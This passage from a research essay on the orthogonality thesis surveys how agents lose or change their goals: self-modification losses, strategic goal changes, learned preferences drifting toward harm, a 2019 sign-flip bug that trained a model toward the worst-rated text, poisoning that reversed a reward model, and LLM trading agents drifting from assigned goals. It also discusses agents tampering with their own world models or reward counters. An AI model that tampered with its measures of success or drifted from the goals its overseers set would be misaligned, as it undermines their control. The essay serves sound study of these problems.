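An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal would avoid the first problem, but it is hard to design. A commenter in the thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* notes that the obvious formula adds up the utility at each moment, measured by the goal the agent has at that moment. This describes the hedonistic agent, which isn't indifferent because it prefers whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a different approach and proves that any goal that doesn't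 place value on the agent's goals themselves has a modified version that makes the agent accept updates. The agent would keep such a goal only as long as the people with the power to change it chose not to.

### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always makes the best choice by its own standard. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly the best. They assume that its initial plan falls short of the best possible one by at most a small amount ε. If the agent can rewrite itself freely, the expected loss in future value by step t, judged by its original goal, can be as large as

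min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most utility an agent can lose from a given step onward is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.10 by step 23, and 10 by step 67. An agent with this γ can get a total utility of at most 10, so by step 67 it may have lost everything it valued.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A rewrite that ruins everything from step 67 onwards loses the agent 10 units at that point, but less than 0.01 when discounted to the first step. The agent may therefore accept the rewrite without exceeding its margin of error. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound doesn't reach its maximum until step 918. If the agent couldn't rewrite itself and stayed within the same margin at every step, its loss would never exceed 0.01.

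Mistaken knowledge does less harm in this model. If an agent always makes the best choice by a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 when γ is 0.9, and this limit doesn't grow over time. The agent rejects any rewrite that looks worse by its slightly wrong utility function, so the error remains but doesn't grow. Tětek and colleagues find the same pattern for agents with a slightly wrong model of the world or too low a discount factor.

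These are worst-case results for agents that can make any change to themselves at any time and that nobody corrects. A real agent may do much better, but the results show that an agent could lose its goal without ever having a reason to want a different one. An agent's changes to itself can also damage its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a change that improves an agent's performance now may make later corrections less effective.

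A more cautious design is the Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that if programs can modify themselves without restriction, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a property will survive a program's next change. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular changes, which are all a Gödel machine needs. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could still use a delusion box, because a proof that the box increases utility would be correct.

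Active inference agents may have a further reason to change slowly. Buteau (2026), in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, argues that the expected free energy of a self-modification, which the agent tries to minimize, grows at least with the square of the modification's size. For changes to preferences, this applies only if the agent expects to get roughly what it prefers. An agent that expects to fail may find changing itself worthwhile.

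### Goals that recommend their own removal

An agent that evaluates its future realistically may still have good reason to give up its goal. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory of how to act self-effacing if it tells people to make themselves believe a different theory. One of his examples, from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug gives the man the best chance of getting what he wants, even though it leaves him unable to act rationally.

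Parfit argues that a theory isn't mistaken just because it is self-effacing. If people achieve its aims better by believing something else, then its advice was good. Similarly, a goal is self-effacing if an agent achieves it better by ceasing to have it. An agent that gives up such a goal has not failed by the standard it started with. Omohundro's agent that wants its stored utility function to be zero is an extreme case, because removing the goal is all it takes to achieve it.

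Bostrom gives reasons besides saving storage for an agent to change its goals. The agent may have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become someone who is moved by compassion. His other reasons are social. For example, others may predict an agent's behavior from its goals, so an agent with an observable wish for revenge may deter attacks that a more forgiving agent would suffer.

Miller and colleagues develop the social reasons with examples from game theory. In one, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Suppose they would ordinarily take $50 each. If one agent visibly changes its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20, because the alternative is nothing. The first agent gets $30 more by changing its goal, which is a gain by its original utility function, since that counted only dollars.

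The advantage shrinks as more agents change, because two agents that both insist on $80 get nothing. If a fraction q of possible partners have changed, an agent that also changes expects 80(1 − q) dollars, while an unchanged agent expects 50(1 − q) + 20q. Changing is better as long as q is below 0.6. When q reaches 0.6, both kinds of agent expect only $32, compared with $50 if nobody had changed, even though each agent that changed was right to do so by its original goal.

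An agent can even change its goal so that its enemies' attacks serve the original one. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants to increase the total number of paperclips and expects to meet hostile agents. It gives itself an intense dislike of green paperclips and makes this visible to everyone. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total.

This does not contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents. The theorem excludes cases where an agent's changes to its own code affect what it observes next. That happens in these examples because other agents can see the change and respond to it. The agent still judges the change by its present goal, which the change serves because of how the others respond.

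A series of such changes can turn a goal into its opposite. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip-maker allies with a thumbtack-maker. To create trust, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a more powerful agent that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

Suppose war would leave 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The allies' shared goal gives each object half a point, so war is worth 60 points and giving in is worth 150. The allies give in, and the agent that started out making paperclips now hates paperclips. Under its original goal, war would have been worth 60 points and giving in would have been worth none.

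The paperclip-maker could have prevented this by including in its new goal a strong objection to any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. Miller and colleagues also point out that allies will trust the agent less if its earlier goals have made its present one easier to change. A thumbtack-maker, for example, has little reason to rely on a partner whose next change could easily erase its new liking for thumbtacks.

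### Goals about the agent itself

In Bostrom's example, a clever mind wants to be stupid, which is a goal about its own intelligence. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis that, according to a summary by lsusr, makes an exception for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. In the LessWrong post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, lsusr argues that this exception covers far more goals than it seems to.

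lsusr considers an AI that wants to change the physical world. The AI is part of that world, so its model of the world has to include itself. lsusr divides the AI into a model that tries to predict the world accurately, a value function that ranks outcomes, and a search process that looks for actions leading to highly ranked outcomes. The model and the search process have different goals. If the search process is much more capable than the model, it may tamper with the model so that the model reports success. If the model is much more capable, it may give the search process false information that leads to actions the model can easily predict.

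lsusr argues that designers have to include the instruction "don't break the world model" in the value function to prevent tampering. If every powerful AI that acts on the physical world needs this instruction, then not every goal can be combined with great intelligence. lsusr added in the comments that this limits which values are viable once an AI is intelligent enough, and doesn't limit how intelligent an AI can be.

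One commenter replied that an agent can want an accurate model simply as a means to its goal. An agent that wants paperclips needs to know where to find wire, so it already has a reason to keep its model accurate. The commenter admitted that the agent must start with a reasonably good model to work out that a better one would help.

Another commenter discussed an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips "as counted by my paperclip-counting-machinery". If a more intelligent version tampers with the machinery to raise the count, it has achieved the goal it was given, so this is not an exception to the orthogonality thesis. If the AI instead wants real paperclips and judges its plans with its present model, it will predict that tampering produces very few of them and will reject the plan. Hibbard made the same argument in reply to Ring and Orseau. The AI doesn't need a separate instruction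 to protect the model.

A third objection concerns the idea that the model would deceive the search process. Suppose the search process would otherwise choose to go left, where the paperclips are, but the model falsely predicts a horde of zombies there to make it go right. To do this, the model would need an accurate picture of the world, a goal of its own and a way to choose actions, which would make it a complete agent inside another agent. A designer could build such a model, but an ordinary model that only learns to predict doesn't need any of these things.

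These objections seem enough to protect ordinary goals, such as making paperclips, but they don't protect goals that really are about the agent's own mind. Suppose an agent's final goal is for its beliefs to be false. It needs true beliefs to carry out a plan, and each success leaves it with fewer of them. Even if it falsified every belief, it might later learn something true by accident and no longer know how to get rid of it.

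One commenter suggested that an agent with a goal about itself might avoid the problem by building a separate optimiser to act on it. lsusr replied that the references would still form a loop, because the optimiser is also part of the world it has to model. But that loop need not limit the optimiser's intelligence. The mind that wants to be stupid could build a clever optimiser to keep it stupid, and its goal would not limit how clever that optimiser could be.

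## How learning and selection change a goal

An agent's goal can change even if the agent is undamaged and never decides to rewrite itself. This happens in some active inference agents because they learn what to prefer from what they observe.

### Preferences learned from experience

An active inference agent can learn its prior preferences by counting its observations. Suppose an agent starts with counts of 9 light observations and 1 dark one. Its preferences are then 0.9 for light and 0.1 for dark, the same as those of the agent that wanted to leave the dark room. Each new observation adds 1 to the matching count. A power cut now keeps the agent in the dark for 90 observations. The table shows how its preferences change, with costs given as surprisal in nats per observation:

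| Dark observations so far | Preference for dark | Cost of a dark room | Cost of a world lit 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.18 |

The preference reverses at the ninth dark observation, when the dark count overtakes the light count. By the time the power returns, the agent's average surprise is only 0.09 nats in the dark room and about 2.2 in the varied world, so it prefers the room it first wanted to leave. If it stays there, every further observation strengthens the preference. If someone moves it back to the varied world, the light count takes about 100 observations to catch up. The same arithmetic applies if "dark" stands for a painful day, so an agent of this kind would come to seek pain after enough painful days.

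This outcome is bad by the agent's original preferences. An agent that foresaw the change would have a reason to freeze its counts if it could, just as a realistic agent has a reason to protect its utility function. But an agent whose counts update automatically can't freeze them.

In *Active Inference*, a 2019 comparison of the theory with reinforcement learning, Sajid and colleagues built agents that learn their preferences by counting. The agents crossed a frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. Other agents, included for comparison, had fixed log preferences of 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, which makes the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole. These agents scored 99.9 out of 100 on average, and 98.9 when the Frisbee and the hole swapped places several times. They updated their beliefs about where the Frisbee was while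 their preference for it stayed the same. Agents with no preferences scored 50, because they reached the hole as often as the Frisbee.

The agents that learned their preferences started with equal counts for every outcome. Some came across the hole first and could not get out, so they kept observing themselves in it and learned to prefer it. Others repeatedly found the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. When Sajid and colleagues let an agent learn about both the lake and its own preferences, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

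Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seekers as successful because they judge an active inference agent by whether it lasts and keeps behaving consistently. But the hole in this game does no lasting harm. If the hole were fatal, an agent would observe itself inside at most once, which is not enough to build up a strong preference for being there. Learning by counting is therefore unlikely to produce a preference for sudden death, but it could produce one for hunger, smoke or anything else an agent survives long enough to observe many times.

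Chance also affects what an agent comes to prefer. Suppose an agent can choose between light and dark, and chooses each with the probability that its current preferences give it. If it starts with one count for each, the share of time it spends in the dark will eventually settle at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 9 counts for light and 1 for dark, it has only a 1 in 512 chance of ending up in the dark more than half the time. An agent that controls its own observations will therefore seldom overturn a well-established preference without something like the power cut.

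A changing environment can keep an agent from forming firm preferences. In *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, Sajid, Tigas and Friston compared agents on a stable lake with agents on one that kept changing. The agents on the stable lake became confident about how they preferred to behave and acted accordingly, while those on the changing lake remained unsure and kept exploring.

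### Designs that prevent drift

A designer can prevent this drift by fixing the preferences that matter most. In models of living things, according to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), preferences usually reflect states in which the organism naturally thrives. Sims suggests that the body's chemistry keeps some expectations fixed, which would explain why a lifetime of hunger doesn't teach an animal to prefer hunger.

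A fixed preference also has to be strong enough to outweigh what the agent learns to prefer. Suppose the agent in the power cut has a fixed preference of 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry, and someone feeds it until the power returns. After that, it can find food only in the varied world. The penalty for staying in the dark is 3.00 nats for hunger plus 0.09 for darkness, or 3.09 in total. The penalty for going out is 0.05 for being fed plus 2.18 for the unfamiliar light, or 2.23, so the agent goes out and eats. But if the power cut had lasted for more than about 240 observations, the learned preference for darkness would have outweighed the fixed preference for food, and the agent would have stayed in and starved. Lowering the preference for hunger to one in a million would raise that limit to about 40 million observations.

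Larger starting counts slow the drift but don't stop it. An agent that started with 900 light observations and 100 dark ones would need more than 800 dark observations to reverse its preference, instead of more than 8.

A stricter design treats some states as off limits. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, use rewards to mark states that an agent is likely to revisit and punishments to mark states where it is never found. Their agent plans by first ruling out every move into a punished state, then looking for the shortest path to a reward. If the agent registered the hole as a punishment, it would avoid the hole from then on, however often it had been there. But something has to mark the hole as a punishment, and if the hole is fatal, the mark has to be there before the agent's first visit.

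### Selection over reward functions

If an agent's preferences for bodily states are fixed, something other than its own experience must have fixed them. Engineers usually set them in AI, and evolution sets them in animals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a formal account of goals therefore needs a formal account of the evolutionary process that produces them.

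Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate fitness, which measures how well an agent does over its life, from reward, which is what the agent learns to pursue. The best reward function is the one that gives agents the highest average fitness across a range of environments, and it need not resemble the fitness measure.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Eating satisfied its hunger for only one step, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. Drinking satisfied its thirst for ten steps on average, but didn't directly increase its fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let the agents learn where the food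 and water were.

Many of these reward functions produced fitter agents than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised being thirsty while hungry. Agents were fittest when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04, while some agents with other rewards drank so much that they ate too little. In this experiment, selection therefore favoured agents that wanted water for its own sake, although water was only a means to fitness.

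Oddly, the best reward function also gave a reward of 1.0 to an agent that had just eaten and was thirsty, but only 0.5 if it wasn't thirsty. This apparent preference for thirst did little harm, because the agent couldn't control whether it became thirsty at that moment. Selection can remove a harmful preference only if the preference affects what the agent does.

In the second experiment, the agent had to open a closed box and eat the food inside on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness at the time but left them ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning about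 the boxes then.

Singh and colleagues searched through a list of reward functions instead of simulating evolution, and they chose the fitness measure themselves. Their definition allows any measure, so an engineer could select the agents that suffer the most injuries in their lifetimes. If the injuries could kill, this would probably favour agents that rationed them, like the patient damage-seeker. Selection removes goals that do badly by the measure in use, which doesn't have to be reproduction, as it is for animals.

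### A network that regulates its own learning

Hunger and thirst didn't affect how well the agents in those experiments could learn. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a neural network whose choices do affect its learning. The network classifies handwritten digits, and each digit can change the network's learning rate, which is how much it adjusts itself after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it.

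At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the network can "ingest" or reject the digit it has just classified. It simulates training on its recent examples at its current learning rate and at the rate that would result from ingesting the digit, and ingests the digit only if the new rate would make it more accurate. Man and colleagues call this a homeostatic network because it regulates an internal state that it depends on to function.

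They tested it on images of digits whose labels kept changing. At each change, two digits swapped labels, so every 0 might now be labeled a 9. When the labels stayed fixed, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one for every 100 digits, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. It had raised its learning rate to suit the pace of change. When the rate of change itself varied, the homeostatic network did best on average, though it was slow to lower its learning rate when swaps became less frequent.

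Man and colleagues describe the network as vulnerable because a misread digit could have an effect the network didn't predict. In their pseudocode, however, the learning rate changes according to the label the network predicts rather than the true one, so a misread digit has exactly the effect the network predicted. The experiment shows that a network in a changing world benefits from adjusting its learning rate, but it doesn't test whether the danger of making mistakes improves learning. It also used only two sets of simple images and didn't compare the method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate.

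The design still shows how a goal could damage an agent's ability to learn. Suppose the network's goal were to ingest low digits for their own sake. Its learning rate starts at 0.005, and each low digit lowers it by 0.0005, so after ten of them the rate would reach zero and the network could no longer learn. The goal would undermine itself only if the labels changed, because the network would soon be ingesting the wrong digits and couldn't correct itself. If the labels stayed the same, it could keep finding low digits using what it had already learned.

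### Training a model towards the worst ratings

Engineers can change a goal more directly than evolution can, sometimes by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues, is an early work on a method that developers still use. People compare samples of a model's text, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to produce text that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the divergence between the new model and the original keeps the text fluent. With r for the score and β for the weight of the penalty, training maximises

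r − β × (divergence from the original model).

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model was still held close to natural language. In effect, training maximised

−r − β × (divergence from the original model).

The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when given an innocent opening to continue. The raters kept following the instructions, and their low ratings reinforced this behavior. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run, as a worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

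The result, they wrote, was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The model's knowledge of language was as useful for the reversed aim as it would have been for the intended one, and nothing in the training method counteracted the reversal. This was one accident with a model that only wrote text, and its output had no effect on whether it kept running. The accident shows that training can produce behaviour that almost nobody wants, but not that such behaviour would last in an agent that had to maintain itself.

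Reward models can also be reversed without a bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single subject area reversed a leading reward model's preferences in seven other areas. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the reward model was built from. A language model trained with the altered reward model would presumably learn from its reversed scores, much as the 2019 model learned from the flipped sign.

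A realistic agent would reject most changes like these, because it judges them by its current goal. But training doesn't normally depend on the agent's approval. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward, whatever the network was disposed to do before.

### Keeping a goal through a long task

A language model's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay the same, because its predictions depend on its context, which is all the text it has been given and has produced so far. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this drift in a simulated investment firm. They gave each model standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The model then traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never directly told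 it to change its own.

The drift score compares the share of its budget that the agent invests according to its goal in an undisturbed run with the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 20 runs for each setting:

| Assigned goal | Pressure towards | Drift scores with a plain statement of the goal |
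|---|---|---|
| Maximise profits | Lower emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | Higher profits | 0.25 to 0.37 |

A score of 0.93 means that an agent that had invested its whole budget in profitable companies would invest only 7 per cent in them under pressure. Agents drifted in both directions, but more strongly away from profit, perhaps because the models' earlier training had made them more concerned about emissions.

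The scores fell significantly when the model was told that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to the assigned goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). This suggests that some of the drift wasn't the loss of a goal. An agent with only a brief instruction might reasonably take emails from the firm's employees and stakeholders as evidence of what the firm wanted.

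Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. The agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means, such as making profits until the firm reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. The longer it had spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted afterwards. Some of this drift occurred because it failed to sell the shares it had bought for the temporary goal. Arike and colleagues treat this as a possible early sign of "intrinsification", in which an agent comes to pursue a means as if it were a final goal.

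They also found that as the context grew longer, agents became more prone to continue patterns in it. An agent whose context is full of profitable trades may make another because a trade usually comes next. The hole-seeking agent on the frozen lake also learned its preference from its own record. But the trading agent still has its original goal in its instructions, so a reminder might be enough to return it to that goal.

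The models in this experiment date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 study of the same problem, still concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

### Whether goals and beliefs evolve together

One argument on the forum LessWrong is that selection shapes an agent's goals and beliefs together, so they can't vary independently. "Goal" has two senses in this argument. An outside observer can say that anything that reliably spreads, even a growing ice crystal, has the goal of spreading. An agent has an internal goal only if its own model of the world represents what it is aiming for.

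An agent can only have internal goals that its model of the world can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit entirely, because an agent is always smaller than the world it models, and some concepts will be too large for it. According to this argument, selection also favours models and internal goals that work together to help the organism spread. For example, animals don't usually want to spread their genes, but they want food and sex and are good at noticing both.

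The experiments by Singh and colleagues give this some support. Their agents learned the route between food and water well but had little experience of the rest of the grid, where their behaviour remained mostly random. Their goals had determined what they learned. If one agent's goal had suddenly changed to reaching a different corner, the agent would at first have been much less competent.

But it could have learned the new route, because an agent that keeps learning can acquire the knowledge a new goal requires. Knowledge gained for one goal can also serve its opposite. An animal that knows where the thorns are can avoid them or seek them out. Similarly, the language model used the same command of English after the sign of its reward had flipped. The limit on concepts doesn't rule out self-undermining goals either, since damage and pain are among the simplest things for an agent to represent.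 Even the worm can detect harmful heat, and reversing the connection between its sensors and its muscles might be enough to send it towards the heat.

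## What this means for the orthogonality thesis

A worm rewired to crawl towards heat would do so only until the heat killed it. Whether its death counts against the orthogonality thesis depends on which version of the thesis we mean, because some versions are about which agents could exist and others are about which could last.

### Versions of the thesis

| Version | Claim about a given goal | What would count against it |
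|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some highly intelligent agent could have the goal at some moment | No such agent could have the goal, even briefly |
| Weak | There is an environment in which such an agent could keep the goal | Such an agent would lose the goal everywhere |
| Strong | Such an agent could keep the goal in any environment | Such an agent would lose the goal somewhere |
| Training | Ordinary training would produce such an agent | Ordinary training steers agents away from the goal |

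Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent might want to prove a statement that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as that of the mind that wants to be stupid, as well as goals so complex that the agent would need years just to check them. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal, and doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His claim covers an agent that wants to damage its own body, but the agent's early death would not count against the claim that it can exist.

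Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that a capable agent could have some goal must believe that no reinforcement learning could ever train such an agent to pursue it, and that a rich society could not build one even if it tried for a million years. He also argues that if even one person has ever had a goal, engineers who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal. His examples of human motives include those of self-cannibals, so they already cover self-damage.

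Another of Armstrong's arguments works less well for self-undermining goals. He imagines an AI with two parts. One part values its own survival above everything, and the other erases the first if the first fails to make progress towards some measurable goal. The AI as a whole then pursues that goal. This design could make paperclips, but it couldn't seek its own destruction, because the first part would be destroyed whether it succeeded or failed. An agent built to want its own shutdown wouldn't have this problem, because it wouldn't need the threat.

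Yudkowsky also asks only that "at least one possible agent" have the goal, but he adds a more demanding claim, which he calls the strong form: wanting something for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond working out how to get it. If aliens paid people for every paperclip, people could plan how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips could plan at least as well. Suppose the aliens instead paid a robot's owners for every dent it made in itself. The owners would work out how to space the dents and when to repair the robot. By the same argument, a robot that wanted the dents for their own sake could do this too. It would find staying in one piece hard, but that difficulty comes from the task of collecting dents, not from wanting them.

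Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals that require a certain way of thinking and not just a certain result, such as making paperclips for a final reason other than valuing paperclips. This exception might cover wanting to be surprised, because surprise depends on what the agent predicts, but it would not cover wanting to be dented.

### Keeping a goal somewhere or everywhere

The weak and strong versions in the table come from Miller and colleagues, who thought Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary" was ambiguous. They accept that their examples, in which an AI changes its goal to influence other agents, count only against the strong version. They treat these examples as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, rather than as exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals, because whether an AI changes its goal usually depends on how intelligent it is.

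The weak version is very hard to refute, because its defender can choose the environment. A mind that wants to be stupid will stay clever if it can't alter itself, and a shutdown-seeker will keep running if it can't open the safe that holds its shutdown button. Both agents keep their goals because they can't achieve them. The mind could still try to achieve its goal, so it also meets this report's stricter definition of persistence.

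Taken literally, the strong version fails for ordinary goals too. A paperclip-maker can't last inside a furnace, or in a world where a more powerful agent destroys every paperclip-maker it finds. Bostrom's claim covers only "more or less" any goal, but hostile environments like these would rule out nearly all goals.

Self-undermining is therefore better understood as a matter of degree. The damage-seeker needs more from its environment than a paperclip-maker does, such as spare parts, time to recover or injuries that are seldom fatal. Better estimates of risk can partly make up for a lack of these.

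The training version is the easiest to challenge. Evolution tends to remove animals that enjoy harmful things, and few engineers would deliberately reward a robot for breaking itself. lsusr's argument that predictive processors avoid surprise also bears on this version, because it is about what one kind of system would learn to do. But training can go wrong, as it did when a sign error reversed a language model's reward. None of this affects whether agents with self-undermining goals are possible.

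### Values that shift with intelligence

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence changes an agent's values without making all agents agree. She rejects both the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and values are independent, and what she calls the diagonality thesis, which holds that all final goals converge as intelligence increases.

Taylor interprets Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis as claiming that an agent's code should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. She objects that some goals can reuse parts of the agent's mind. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify a goal from scratch but only 10 if the goal refers to something the agent already computes. If each extra bit makes a program half as likely, as in the theories behind AIXI, the agent with the 10-bit goal is about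 a million times as likely as the one with the 30-bit goal.

Taylor also argues that agents become more consistent as they become more intelligent. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the fruit it started with. A more intelligent agent would notice this and revise its preferences. Its understanding of the world would also change, and some of its old goals might then no longer make sense. Taylor suggests that paperclips seem most natural to a mind about as intelligent as ours.

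A LessWrong essay, *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis*, similarly argues that goals become more complex as intelligence increases. A simple AI might aim for a certain shape and colour, while a more intelligent one would recognise the same object as cheese or even as a digital asset. A commenter replies that an outside observer could describe both agents' goals in the same fixed terms. That would let the observer compare the goals, but it doesn't explain how an agent should translate its own goal when its picture of the world changes.

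Taylor also argues that the same behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose one agent thinks rain and sun are equally likely and values winning a bet on either equally. Another thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, but values winning a bet on rain half as much as winning one on sun. Both agents find the two bets equally attractive. If greater intelligence changes beliefs, it is therefore hard to be sure that it leaves values unchanged.

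Evidence can sometimes distinguish an agent with a final goal from one that only acts that way because of a belief. A robot that dents itself because it expects aliens to pay it will stop if it learns that nobody is paying, while one that wants the dents will carry on. But if the robot expects payment in another universe, no evidence from this one will show whether the payment is real. Taylor therefore suggests moving the payment to the distant future or another universe, where believing in it works much like having a final goal.

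She models an agent with limited reasoning ability using Logical Induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market in which computer programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so their probabilities can settle at different levels, but the market still makes them more consistent with one another over time. If some of the statements represented how good various outcomes were, the agent's values would shift as it reasoned, but not every agent would end up with the same values.

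These arguments are strongest against agents whose values are vague or inconsistent. Taylor accepts that the standard theories of ideal reasoning leave the utility function open, so a perfectly consistent agent could still want to be damaged. Her claim that simpler goals are more natural even favours some of the goals that seem most likely to undermine themselves. A learning agent already calculates how wrong its predictions are, so making it want surprise would take very little extra code. Surprisal, the mathematical measure of surprise, would also remain well defined if our theories of physics changed radically, while the concept of a paperclip may not.

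Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are only about three degrees away from moving together completely, but adds that the question behind this guess is unclear. If the guess means that few goals survive an increase in intelligence, then the goal of making paperclips would be unlikely to survive, as would the goal of seeking damage.

### Intelligence as its own goal

The philosopher Nick Land argues that the drives that help with nearly everything else, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In the same passage, quoted by Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he argues that nature has only ever created final values by exaggerating useful means. The agents in Singh and colleagues' experiment fit this description, since selection led them to want water for its own sake when it was only a means to eating.

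Land thinks the most important of these drives is the drive to become more intelligent. An agent that puts everything into improving its own mind should outcompete one that keeps some other goal, so only the first kind will survive in the long run. In a thought experiment that Land adapts, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Land asks what Gandhi should do if the pill would instead make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Refusing would mean trusting his present values over the judgement of a better mind.

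Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or study how the pill works before deciding. Even if he fell behind people who took the pill, that would show only that they were more powerful, not that his values were mistaken or impossible to keep.

Land's argument from competition also assumes that having another goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, which grow by 10 per cent at each step. One reinvests everything, while the other uses 1 per cent of its resources to make paperclips at each step and reinvests the rest. After 100 steps, the paperclip-maker has only about 37 per cent as much as its rival. But if it makes no paperclips until the competition is over, it keeps up. Assuming it can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, waiting serves its goal better if its discount factor per step is above about 0.91.

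Competition of this kind therefore favours patience more than any particular goal. A patient damage-seeker could also protect itself until it had built up a supply of spare bodies to break, and it would outcompete an impatient paperclip-maker.

*Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, another LessWrong essay, argues that a competent paperclip-making AI would fill space with intelligence anyway. Paperclips can't respond to unexpected threats, so the AI would have to create minds that could. It would need many of them, each able to make its own decisions, because signals can't travel faster than light. The spread of intelligence would then not be evidence that anyone wanted intelligence for its own sake.

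A commenter on that essay points out that the original AI would have to ensure that all these minds kept wanting paperclips. This is probably the best support for Land's position. If the copies' goals drift a little each time an AI expands, an AI that wants paperclips may lose control of its descendants. An AI that values any intelligence, wherever it occurs, would lose less from this drift. How much this matters depends on how accurately a capable AI can copy its goals, which nobody yet knows.

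Pollack accepts that all natural values may have evolved as means to survival, but thinks that people would then be free to adopt any goal they liked. An engineer has a similar freedom when building a machine.

In the theory Goertzel presents in *Open-Ended Motivations*, making endless paperclips is a self-undermining goal. An "open-ended intelligence", which keeps developing as an individual, would not cover the universe with paperclips, because that would destroy its individuality. Goertzel grants that a paperclip-maker may be possible, but compares it to an atom bomb and thinks we should see it as a runaway physical process instead of a general intelligence. Yudkowsky's answer to such definitions is that they don't change what the machine can do. If it can predict, plan and build factories, it is just as powerful whatever we call it. It also needn't turn its own hardware into paperclips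 until it has used up everything else.

### The cost of separating goals from skills

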